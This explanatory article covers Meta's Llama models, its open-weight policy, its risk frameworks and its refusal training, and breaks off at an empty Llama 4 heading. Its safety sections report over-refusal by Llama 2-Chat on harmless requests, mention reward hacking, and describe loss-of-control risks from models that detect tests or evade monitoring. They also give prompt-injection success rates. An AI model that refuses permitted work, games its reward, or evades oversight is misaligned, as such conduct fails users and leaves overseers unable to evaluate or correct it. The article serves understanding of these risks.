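# Meta's GenAI group, 2023–2025: the Llama models, open weights and safety practice

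## What was Meta's GenAI group, and what did it build?

Meta's GenAI group was the part of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, that developed the company's generative AI products between 2023 and 2025. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the group on 27 February 2023, and Ahmad Al-Dahle led it. It built Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4, which are families of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta let almost anyone download the models. In 2025 Meta broke up the group, and a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, took over its work.

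### Weights and training

A large language model is a very big mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The program writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the function again. The function's output depends on billions of numbers inside it, called weights or parameters. The code around the weights is short and well known, but the weights themselves are expensive to produce. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines or train it further for another purpose.

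Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the weights start out random. Developers feed the model a huge amount of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust the weights slightly after every batch to make the right tokens more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions instead of an answer. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by tuning the weights on example answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers they prefer. Most of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also comes from this stage.

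A model has open weights if its developer publishes the numbers it learned in training for download, usually under a licence. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source, because the licence may forbid some uses. The alternative is to keep the weights private and sell access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### A product group beside a research laboratory

Zuckerberg announced the team in an Instagram post three months after ChatGPT's release, calling it "a new top-level product group at Meta focused on generative AI". Barinka (2023), in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, reported that the group would start with dozens of employees from teams across the company, and that Al-Dahle would report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Al-Dahle had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020. Zuckerberg planned text chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, image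 filters and advertising formats for Instagram, and later "AI personas" to help people in various ways.

Meta already had plenty of generative AI research. But it was slow to put that research into products, where it had been more cautious than Microsoft and Google, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*. In April 2023, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told Nikkei Asia that he, Zuckerberg and Cox were spending "most" of their time on the new AI team (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

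The research came largely from FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), a laboratory Yann LeCun founded at Meta in 2013. FAIR published its work and had no products to ship. In a 2022 reorganisation, Meta moved it into Reality Labs Research, the research side of the virtual-reality business, but left its mission of open science unchanged (Meta, 2022). FAIR made the first LLaMA model, as The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software companies, notes in its history of the series. Meta released LLaMA to researchers who applied for it on 24 February 2023, three days before Zuckerberg's post, and copies soon leaked.

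Five months after the LLaMA paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) listed 68 authors under a new affiliation, "GenAI, Meta". Its first author, Hugo Touvron, had also led the LLaMA paper, so at least some of the expertise carried over. But according to Fortune (2025), more than half of LLaMA's 14 authors left Meta within six months of publishing it.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is signed only "Llama Team, AI @ Meta", which could mean either GenAI or FAIR. Other evidence points to GenAI. Two days after Llama 3.1 launched in July 2024, Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* introduced Spisak, who led Llama's product work, as a director "for Generative AI at Meta". In April 2025, Fortune attributed the newest Llama model to the GenAI team and not to FAIR.

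In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that he was bringing the two groups "closer together". The concrete change, as PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring* reported, was that LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, would report to Cox, the executive in charge of Meta's apps, instead of Bosworth. FAIR kept its name and was still a separate unit in May 2025, when Cox divided the company's other AI staff into a products team and a models team, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) described the January change as a merger and compared it with Google's decision to combine its Brain and DeepMind laboratories, but that description now looks too strong.

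The group's first prominent consumer product, released in September 2023, was a set of chatbots with celebrity personas. Meta broadly launched Meta AI, a general assistant comparable to ChatGPT, in April 2024. The assistant ran on Llama 3 and had its own website. The same models served people chatting in Meta's apps and outside developers who downloaded the weights. Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), from a copyright case about Llama's training data, cites Meta's estimates that generative AI would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion of revenue in 2025 and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

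### The models

These were the group's main releases. Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the answer.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 2 trillion | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 8,192 |
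| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | about 15 trillion (15.6 trillion for the 405B) | 128,000 |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion | up to 9 trillion | 128,000 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 billion | over 15 trillion | 128,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion, 17 billion active | about 40 trillion | 10 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion, 17 billion active | about 22 trillion | 1 million |

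("Active" applies to Llama 4 because each token passes through only part of its network, a design known as mixture of experts.)

The architecture hardly changed up to Llama 3.3. Llama 2 kept much the same design as LLaMA, with 40% more training data and twice the context length. For Llama 3, the team stayed with a standard dense network, in which every token uses all the weights, because it considered this more stable to train than a mixture of experts. It attributed Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to scale.

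Much of the work therefore went into cleaning text. The Llama 3 team removed duplicate pages, then removed any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This got rid of navigation menus and cookie warnings. It also removed some good text that was common, but the resulting models tested better, so the team kept the rule. To judge quality, the team gave the chat version of its previous model, Llama 2, a description of a good document and used it to grade a set of web pages. They then trained a smaller, faster classifier on those grades to score the rest. They chose the proportions of each kind of text by training small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict how a large model would perform. The final mixture was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

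Some of the training text came from pirated books, and the details are public because thirteen authors, among them Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued. Touvron and colleagues had described Llama 2's data as coming from "publicly available sources". According to Judge Chhabria's order, the data for the first two Llama generations included Books3, a collection that contained the plaintiffs' books. In October 2022 Meta also downloaded Library Genesis, a "shadow library" that gives away books regardless of copyright, to see whether such text was worth licensing. It approached publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Licensing proved difficult, partly because individual authors usually hold the rights in question, and in spring 2023, after the matter had been raised with Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the Library Genesis copies. In early 2024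 it downloaded Anna's Archive, an even larger compilation. On 25 June 2025 Chhabria ruled that training on the thirteen authors' books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The US Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*., says that three of the four statutory factors favoured Meta. But Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not shown that text from Llama would flood the market for their books, and he wrote that in many circumstances such copying will be illegal. He did not decide the claim that Meta had passed books on to other users while downloading them by torrent. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that a related suit by Entrepreneur Media is due for trial on 3 May 2027.

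### How much computing Llama 3.1 took

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in a pre-training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting what happens to each weight for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more. For the largest Llama 3.1 model the rule gives

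6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

which is the figure the Llama team itself reports. For the largest Llama 2 model it gives

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^23.

Meta's hardware records for Llama 2 allow a rough check of the figure of 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Training the 70B model took 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. That works out to about 136 trillion operations per second per chip, a little over 40% of the A100's nominal maximum, which is a believable rate for a run of this kind.

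In one year, the compute used in the group's largest training run grew about 45-fold, with 5.8 times as many weights and 7.8 times as many tokens. The Llama team puts the increase at "almost 50×" because it gives Llama 2's corpus as 1.8 trillion tokens, while Touvron and colleagues give 2 trillion. For a mixture of experts, the same rule counts only active parameters, so Llama 4 Maverick needed about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, well under a tenth of the 405B run. This estimate excludes the compute used to train Behemoth, the much larger unreleased model that Meta used to help train Maverick.

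Few companies could have done this in 2024. Zuckerberg said that January that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, and Kahn cites analysts' estimates that only Microsoft received as many as Meta in 2023. The team also put effort into the smaller models, training the 8B and 70B versions for much longer than is efficient for getting the best model from a given training budget. A small model trained this way takes more compute to train than a larger one of the same quality, but less to run, which suits people who download it.

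### Where Llama 3.1 stood in July 2024

Llama 2 had been a generation behind GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, the 70B model scored 68.9, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0 but far short of GPT-4's 86.4. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it scored 29.9, compared with GPT-4's 67.0.

A year later most of that gap had closed. In the Llama team's own comparison, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6 on a version of MMLU that lets the model reason before answering, against 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval it scored 89.0, against 90.2 for GPT-4o and 92.0 for Claude. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 73.8, behind GPT-4o at 76.6 and ahead of Claude at 71.1. It compared least well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 51.1, against 53.6 for GPT-4o and 59.4 for Claude.

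Differences of a point or so mean little here. When the team ran MMLU the older way, with five worked examples and no reasoning, Llama fell behind both rivals, scoring 87.3 against their 89.1 and 89.9. The team's claim to be "close to matching the state-of-the-art" seems about right for July 2024, although newer models have since passed all three systems. At that time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were available only through their makers' services, while anyone with enough hardware who accepted Meta's licence could download Llama 3.1 405B and change it.

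## Why did Meta release the weights, and how did it judge that safe?

Meta initially offered the weights of the first LLaMA only to approved researchers. On 3 March 2023, about a week after it began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Anyone could then download it. Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*.

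In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they called the leak predictable and said Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. As an example, they noted that LLaMA would write a note asking someone for money while posing as their son, and ChatGPT refused. The comparison was a little unfair, since LLaMA had only been pre-trained and not yet trained to refuse anything. The senators also asked whether Meta had a policy on when a model should stay private. Meta did not publish a formal one until February 2025.

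On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone, for commercial use as well as research. It held back the 34-billion-parameter version because the team had not had time to do enough red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output.

### Meta's reasons

In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues gave mostly public-spirited reasons for releasing the weights. More people could find the model's faults and build on it, and small companies could use it without paying to train their own, which would help them compete with larger ones. The researchers accepted that some people would misuse the model, but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

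Zuckerberg was franker about the business case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta's apps run on Apple's phones, and he resented Apple's fees and its control over what Meta could ship. He did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If outside developers built their tools around Llama, Meta would benefit from their work, as it had when it published its server designs and suppliers standardised on them. Meta would also lose little by giving the model away, he argued, because it did not make its money by selling access to models and rivals would soon catch up anyway. Sceptics told AFP, in a report carried by The Star as *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to upset the market with a free model. These motives suggest that Meta would stay open only as long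 as it suited the company, though they don't make the safety case wrong.

On safety, Zuckerberg argued in the letter that many outsiders would inspect an open model, and that large institutions with more computing power could use it to hold off smaller attackers. He also thought China would steal the weights of closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly hurt American start-ups and universities. That last argument is weak because a public download is also available to criminals, whereas a stolen copy may stay with one government.

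### What the licence allowed

Llama was free of charge, but Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to get a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A company that passed that mark later did not need one. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals and discussed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The clause is hard to reconcile with talk of a level playing field, though it affected very few companies.

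The licence included an acceptable use policy that banned using Llama 2 for crime, malware, disinformation, weapons, military purposes or espionage, among other things. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke the rules, and they would then have to delete the model. But Meta couldn't see what people did with copies on their own machines, so the policy mainly constrained companies with lawyers.

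Llama 2's licence also prohibited using the model's output to improve any other large language model. This ruled out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, as Mitchell (2024) showed in a line-by-line comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, Willison welcomed the change and called it significant. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) still requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

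In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation there. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in such models to people who live in the EU or companies based there. This covers the whole Llama 4 release, because both models accept images. EU residents may still use products that others have built on the models, and those who work for a non-EU company may use the models for that work.

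Because of conditions like these, "open weights" is a more accurate term for Llama than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, says Llama does not qualify. The definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups, which conflicts with the 700-million clause and the EU exclusion, and against fields of use, which conflicts with the acceptable use policy. In October 2024 the organisation added a definition for AI systems that requires developers to describe their training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta has not done this for Llama. In the discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one contributor cited Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans as a further reason to stop calling Llama open source.

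### The case against release, and the reply

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban users, fix faults and switch the model off, but it has none of these controls over copies that other people run from released weights. Users can also remove the safeguards for far less than the model cost to build. The release is permanent and the tools around the model keep improving, so tests on release day may understate what the model will eventually help someone do. This is a serious objection to releasing weights, and neither a stricter licence nor better refusal training would resolve it.

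The usual reply appeals to marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). For each threat, they would first establish what an attacker can already do with a search engine and existing software, and how well existing defences cope. They would then ask how much the open model adds and how hard that addition is to defend against. They found that most research on misuse had skipped this comparison. Zuckerberg used the same test in his letter when he asked whether a model helps attackers beyond what they could quickly find on Google.

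This is the right comparison, but much depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes existing AI models, each release raises it for the next. Many small increases in risk could then add up to a large one without any single release failing the test.

Events in November 2024 gave both sides some support. Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but could do little else. But the model was small and out of date, and China had capable models of its own, so Llama probably added little. A few days later Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama despite the ban on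 military use. Until then the ban had held back the Americans, who respected the licence, without stopping the Chinese researchers.

### What the Llama 3 studies measured

Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta tried to measure marginal risk with uplift studies, which test how much more people can do with a model than with existing tools. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the hacking study.

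The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half with experience in offensive security and half technical staff without it. Each volunteer spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer with the help of a search engine, then an hour attacking a different computer with both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed: scanning the network, finding a possible weakness, exploiting it, and gaining full control.

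Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, or about 1.3 per person compared with 1.0. Experts completed 6% fewer with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). No novice gained full control of either computer.

This result does not prove that the model gave no help. The study had no separate control group, and everyone did the hour without the model first. The researchers randomised which computer each person attacked first, which accounts for differences in difficulty but not for practice. Volunteers may have done better in the second hour because of what they had just learned, or worse because the session was running late. Wan and colleagues list both problems and say the design could detect only large effects. A 22% gain for novices is compatible with no help at all, and also with help that would matter across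 thousands of attackers. The two computers were also among the easiest on the training site, so the results may not carry over to harder targets.

The study did avoid the common mistake of giving volunteers a model that refuses to help them. A low score in that case may reflect the model's safeguards, which an attacker with the weights could remove. The volunteers here used what the researchers call an "unmoderated" model, so refusals probably do not explain the result.

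Meta also ran tests without human attackers. For phishing, Wan and colleagues had a version of the model without safety training try to deceive simulated victims. Human graders gave Llama 3.1 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. This is evidence of low marginal risk only in the sense that a comparable model was already on sale, although OpenAI could cut off people who abused GPT-4 Turbo. When Llama models attacked a Windows computer on their own, they found open services but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness. The researchers did not use more elaborate prompting or train the models for the task, and they acknowledge that a skilled attacker who did so might get further.

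The Llama team's study of chemical and biological weapons was better designed. Teams of two, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Control teams had the internet. The others also had Llama 3 models with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Experts scored four stages of each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. Access to the models did not significantly improve the plans, either overall or when the Llama team analysed the two model sizes and the two kinds of weapon separately.

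This study had a control group, so it avoids the practice problem. But the Llama team did not publish the number of participating teams, their scores or the smallest effect the study could have detected. It mentions a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, but gives no figures. It does not say whether it had switched off the models' refusals, which matters at least as much here as in the hacking study. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the result on trust. The study also assessed written plans, which are easier to produce than a working weapon.

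Hong and colleagues later tested laboratory work itself in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigning 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, which was not a significant difference. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit. The trial supports Meta's 2024 judgement about Llama 3, since it found no large effect even with newer models, though it covered only novices and so does not show that later open models would be safe with more skilled users.

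### The Frontier AI Framework

In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies promised to say when they would consider a model too dangerous. Meta (2025) published the resulting Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It starts from six catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to what a model would have to do to cause them. Three concern cybersecurity: automated attacks on well-protected companies, automated discovery and use of unknown software flaws, and fraud on a very large scale. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons, and range from people with little skill obtaining known weapons to experts developing new biological agents.

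For each catastrophic outcome, Meta described threat scenarios, which are essential steps toward causing it. A model's risk level depended on how much it would help someone carry out such a scenario. In 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the three levels but changes their meaning.

| Level | 2025 framework | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift. Meta may release the model. | No substantial contribution to a threat scenario. Meta may deploy the model. |
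| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario. Meta does not release the model, limits access to a core research team and works to reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could contribute substantially to a scenario. Meta deploys only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts. | Further development could contribute substantially to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one despite safeguards. Meta continues only with safeguards that bring the risk within acceptable levels. |

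The 2025 version improved on the informal judgements behind Llama 2 because it named conditions under which Meta would keep a model private or stop work on it. But those conditions were hard to meet. A model reached the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without it, so Meta's model would not count as critical if another company's could do the same. Meta also defined uplift by comparison with people who had textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so the baseline would rise with each release. Meta set no numerical thresholds because it said the science was not good enough, and it left the final decision to senior managers.

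SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades companies on how they manage AI risks, gave Meta a poor score of 22% in July 2025. The other companies also scored poorly, and the highest score was Anthropic's 35%.

The successor deals with part of the baseline problem. An outcome now counts as new if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so Meta can no longer dismiss an outcome because competitors' models already make it possible. "Substantially contribute" is also an easier condition to meet than "uniquely enable". Meta assigns the level before it applies safeguards, and promises to publish a report on the risks of each major release. It must update that report if it later releases the weights of a closed model.

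The new framework also adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The framework covers two ways this could begin. Developers might become unable to judge a model's safety before deployment, for instance because it recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or unable to monitor it in use because it disables or evades monitoring systems. Unlike the risks from weapons and hacking, this one depends little on whether the weights are public, since it could arise inside Meta.

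The change in the table from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is partly a change of wording rather than a relaxation, because the 2025 version also allowed release once the risk was down to moderate. The harder question for open models is which safeguards count. Refusal training may reduce the risk from a model on Meta's servers, but it cannot reduce the risk from a model whose users can remove that training.

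### Muse and the end of open by default

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a post about "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a model from the division that had taken over GenAI's work, and kept its weights private. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights.

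Meta has therefore not given up open weights, but it no longer releases its main models that way by default. Safety may be one reason. The business case has also changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business, but Meta's developer site now offers an API, which lets other companies' software use models on Meta's servers.

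## How were the models trained to refuse harmful requests, and how well did it work?

Llama 2-Chat, the version of Llama 2 tuned for conversation, was the first Llama model Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. The team did this in post-training and kept toxic text in the pre-training corpus, partly so that the model could learn to recognise hate speech. On ToxiGen, a test built from statements about minority groups, the 70B model produced toxic text about 25% of the time before tuning and 0.01% of the time after.

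### Training Llama 2-Chat

Training began with demonstrations, for which annotators wrote prompts they thought might draw out a harmful answer, then wrote the answer the model should give. Under their guidelines, the answers were to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and offer further help where possible. Touvron and colleagues stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'.

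From then on the team relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model towards answers that people prefer. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and recorded how much better it was. Meta collected over 1.4 million such comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for safety. In 35% of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, so the annotator could only pick the less bad one.

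The team used the comparisons to train reward models. These are copies of the chat model that output a score instead of text. Their training minimises

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

where the two r's are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. Leaving out m, the loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.

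Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict, as when a user asks for instructions for making a bomb. The safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94% of the test pairs of answers in which they had found one answer significantly better, but on only 64.5% of all pairs.

To combine the two scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the team used this rule:

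- If the team had tagged the prompt as risky, or the safety score is below 0.15, the safety score counts.
- Otherwise, the helpfulness score counts.

One of the paper's prompts asks for a scam email requesting $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email and the final version refused. With invented scores for two such answers, the rule works like this:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Result if tagged | Result if not tagged |
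|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the email | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refuses and explains why | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The refusal scores higher either way. But if the safety model had been less sensitive and given the email 0.20, the email would have counted as a good answer on an untagged prompt, with a score of 0.90.

The safety model often missed unsafe answers. At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and it flagged 55% of all unsafe answers (a recall of 0.55). In one of the paper's examples, an answer explaining how to set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety, above the threshold, and 0.98 for helpfulness. The rule therefore depended heavily on the team tagging risky prompts in advance.

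The team put the scores to use in two ways. In rejection sampling, the 70B model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. The smaller models learned from the 70B model's answers. For the last of five rounds the team added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which scores the model's answers as it writes them and adjusts the weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Here the reward was

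reward = combined score − β × KL,

where the combined score is a rescaled version of the rule's result and KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those it started with. The penalty discourages reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well with the reward model but that people dislike. Throughout, annotators kept comparing answers from the newest version, since a reward model becomes less accurate on answers unlike those it learned from.

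Finally, the team used safety context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, collected the safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This made some answers worse. When asked whether the Republican Party's elephant stood for laziness, the model had originally explained the nineteenth-century cartoon behind the symbol, but after distillation it lectured the user about stereotypes. The team therefore applied the method only to adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only when the safety model scored it higher than the old one.

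### How safe was Llama 2-Chat?

More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including Meta employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as election fraud and cybersecurity. Over several rounds with the 7B model, the number of prompts that produced a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour, or from about one every 33 minutes to less than one every two hours. This is good evidence of improvement against those testers, but the team trained each new version on what earlier rounds had found, and it tested only answers in English. A determined attacker with a different approach might have found violating answers faster.

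The team also compared Llama 2-Chat with other chatbots on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of its competitors, including ChatGPT. The 34B version and Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, both had rates of around 4%, but Falcon's was low largely because it gave answers of a sentence or two that raters found unhelpful. All the models did worse in longer conversations.

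Touvron and colleagues warned that the content standards behind these ratings were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat. Meta had trained the model on its own idea of a safe answer, then judged every model's answers by much the same idea. The raters agreed closely, but this doesn't remove the bias, because they were all applying Meta's standards. The results are better evidence that Llama 2-Chat learned Meta's policy than that it was safer than ChatGPT.

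### Over-refusal

To test whether safety training made the model less helpful, the team trained six versions on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed flat. Taken alone, these averages suggest that safety training did not reduce helpfulness.

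A direct count of false refusals, where the model declines a harmless request, found that they increased as the team added safety data. On ordinary prompts they remained very rare, rising from 0.006% to 0.05%. On 210 borderline prompts, which the team had written to sound dangerous but be harmless, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and warned the user about cocaine. It also refused to help someone make a "bomb drink" for a party. When a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, versions trained with little safety data supplied them, the version with a quarter of the safety data refused but offered some milder ones, and the versions with half or more offered none.

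The averages didn't show this because few ordinary prompts contain words like "bomb". The model could be quite annoying for anyone whose work involves such words. Touvron and colleagues conceded that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far".

### Llama 3 and the two error rates

For Llama 3, the team tried to balance the violation rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that get an answer breaking the safety policy, against the false refusal rate. Tracking only the violation rate would reward a model that refuses everything. In addition to adversarial prompts, annotators now wrote borderline ones, such as how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend, and paired them with helpful answers. The team also wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals, presumably in response to the lecturing tone of Llama 2's.

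*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a simpler training method as well. The team kept demonstrations and rejection sampling but replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), because the more complex methods tend to be less stable and harder to scale. DPO learns straight from pairs of answers and needs no reward model to score new ones during this step. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected]),

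where each Δ is the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of that answer's probability, compared with the starting model. This is nearly the same formula as the one for Llama 2's reward model, with the chat model's own probabilities in place of scores. The β again controls how far the model may drift.

The team found that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity, and that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to become comparably safe. Safety training in English did not carry over well to other languages, so the team had to collect safety data for each language.

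On Meta's internal tests, which used more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, the 405B model had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but a higher false refusal rate. With Llama Guard, a separate filter, it was at least as safe as two commercial systems in every language Meta supported, with competitive false refusal rates. Meta said it anonymised all three competitors because outsiders could not reproduce the results. That is fair to the competitors, but readers cannot tell whether Meta chose strong ones, so the comparison deserves little weight.

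### Llama Guard and its price

Llama Guard 3 is a version of the 8B Llama 3 model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It covers 13 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation, as well as misuse of tools that run code. A developer can use it to check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. In English, checking both cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%.

These percentages are relative to the 405B model's rates without a filter. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly answers 100 of 1,000 adversarial prompts and wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 borderline ones. The Llama team's figures then imply the following:

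| Filter | Violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Prompts only | 24 | 195 |
| Answers only | 25 | 125 |
| Both | 14 | 202 |

Checking only the answers seems to be the best trade-off for most uses. Adding the check on prompts would stop 11 more violations but cause 77 more false refusals. Prompts are harder to judge, presumably because an alarming question can have a harmless answer. The false refusals here are on borderline prompts, so ordinary users would see far fewer.

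Outside English, the filter reduced violations less but also caused a smaller rise in false refusals. In French, checking both prompts and responses cut violations by 59% and raised false refusals by 29%. The effect also varied by type of harm. In English, the filter removed all the violations involving elections or defamation but only 62% of those involving suicide and self-harm. Developers can switch categories on or off, or leave out the filter altogether, as anyone misusing the weights would.

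Meta released Llama Guard as part of Purple Llama, a project it began in December 2023 to publish safety tools and tests for developers. The project also includes CyberSecEval, the series of security tests that included the hacking study. One of its tests covers prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text from an outside source, such as a web page, as if they came from its user. These attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time against the 405B model, which was more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro but less so than Mixtral, another open model. That is a serious weakness for an assistant that reads email or browses the web. With Llama 3.1, Meta released Prompt Guard, a small filter for such attacks, which caught 71% of the injections in one test and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text.

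### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

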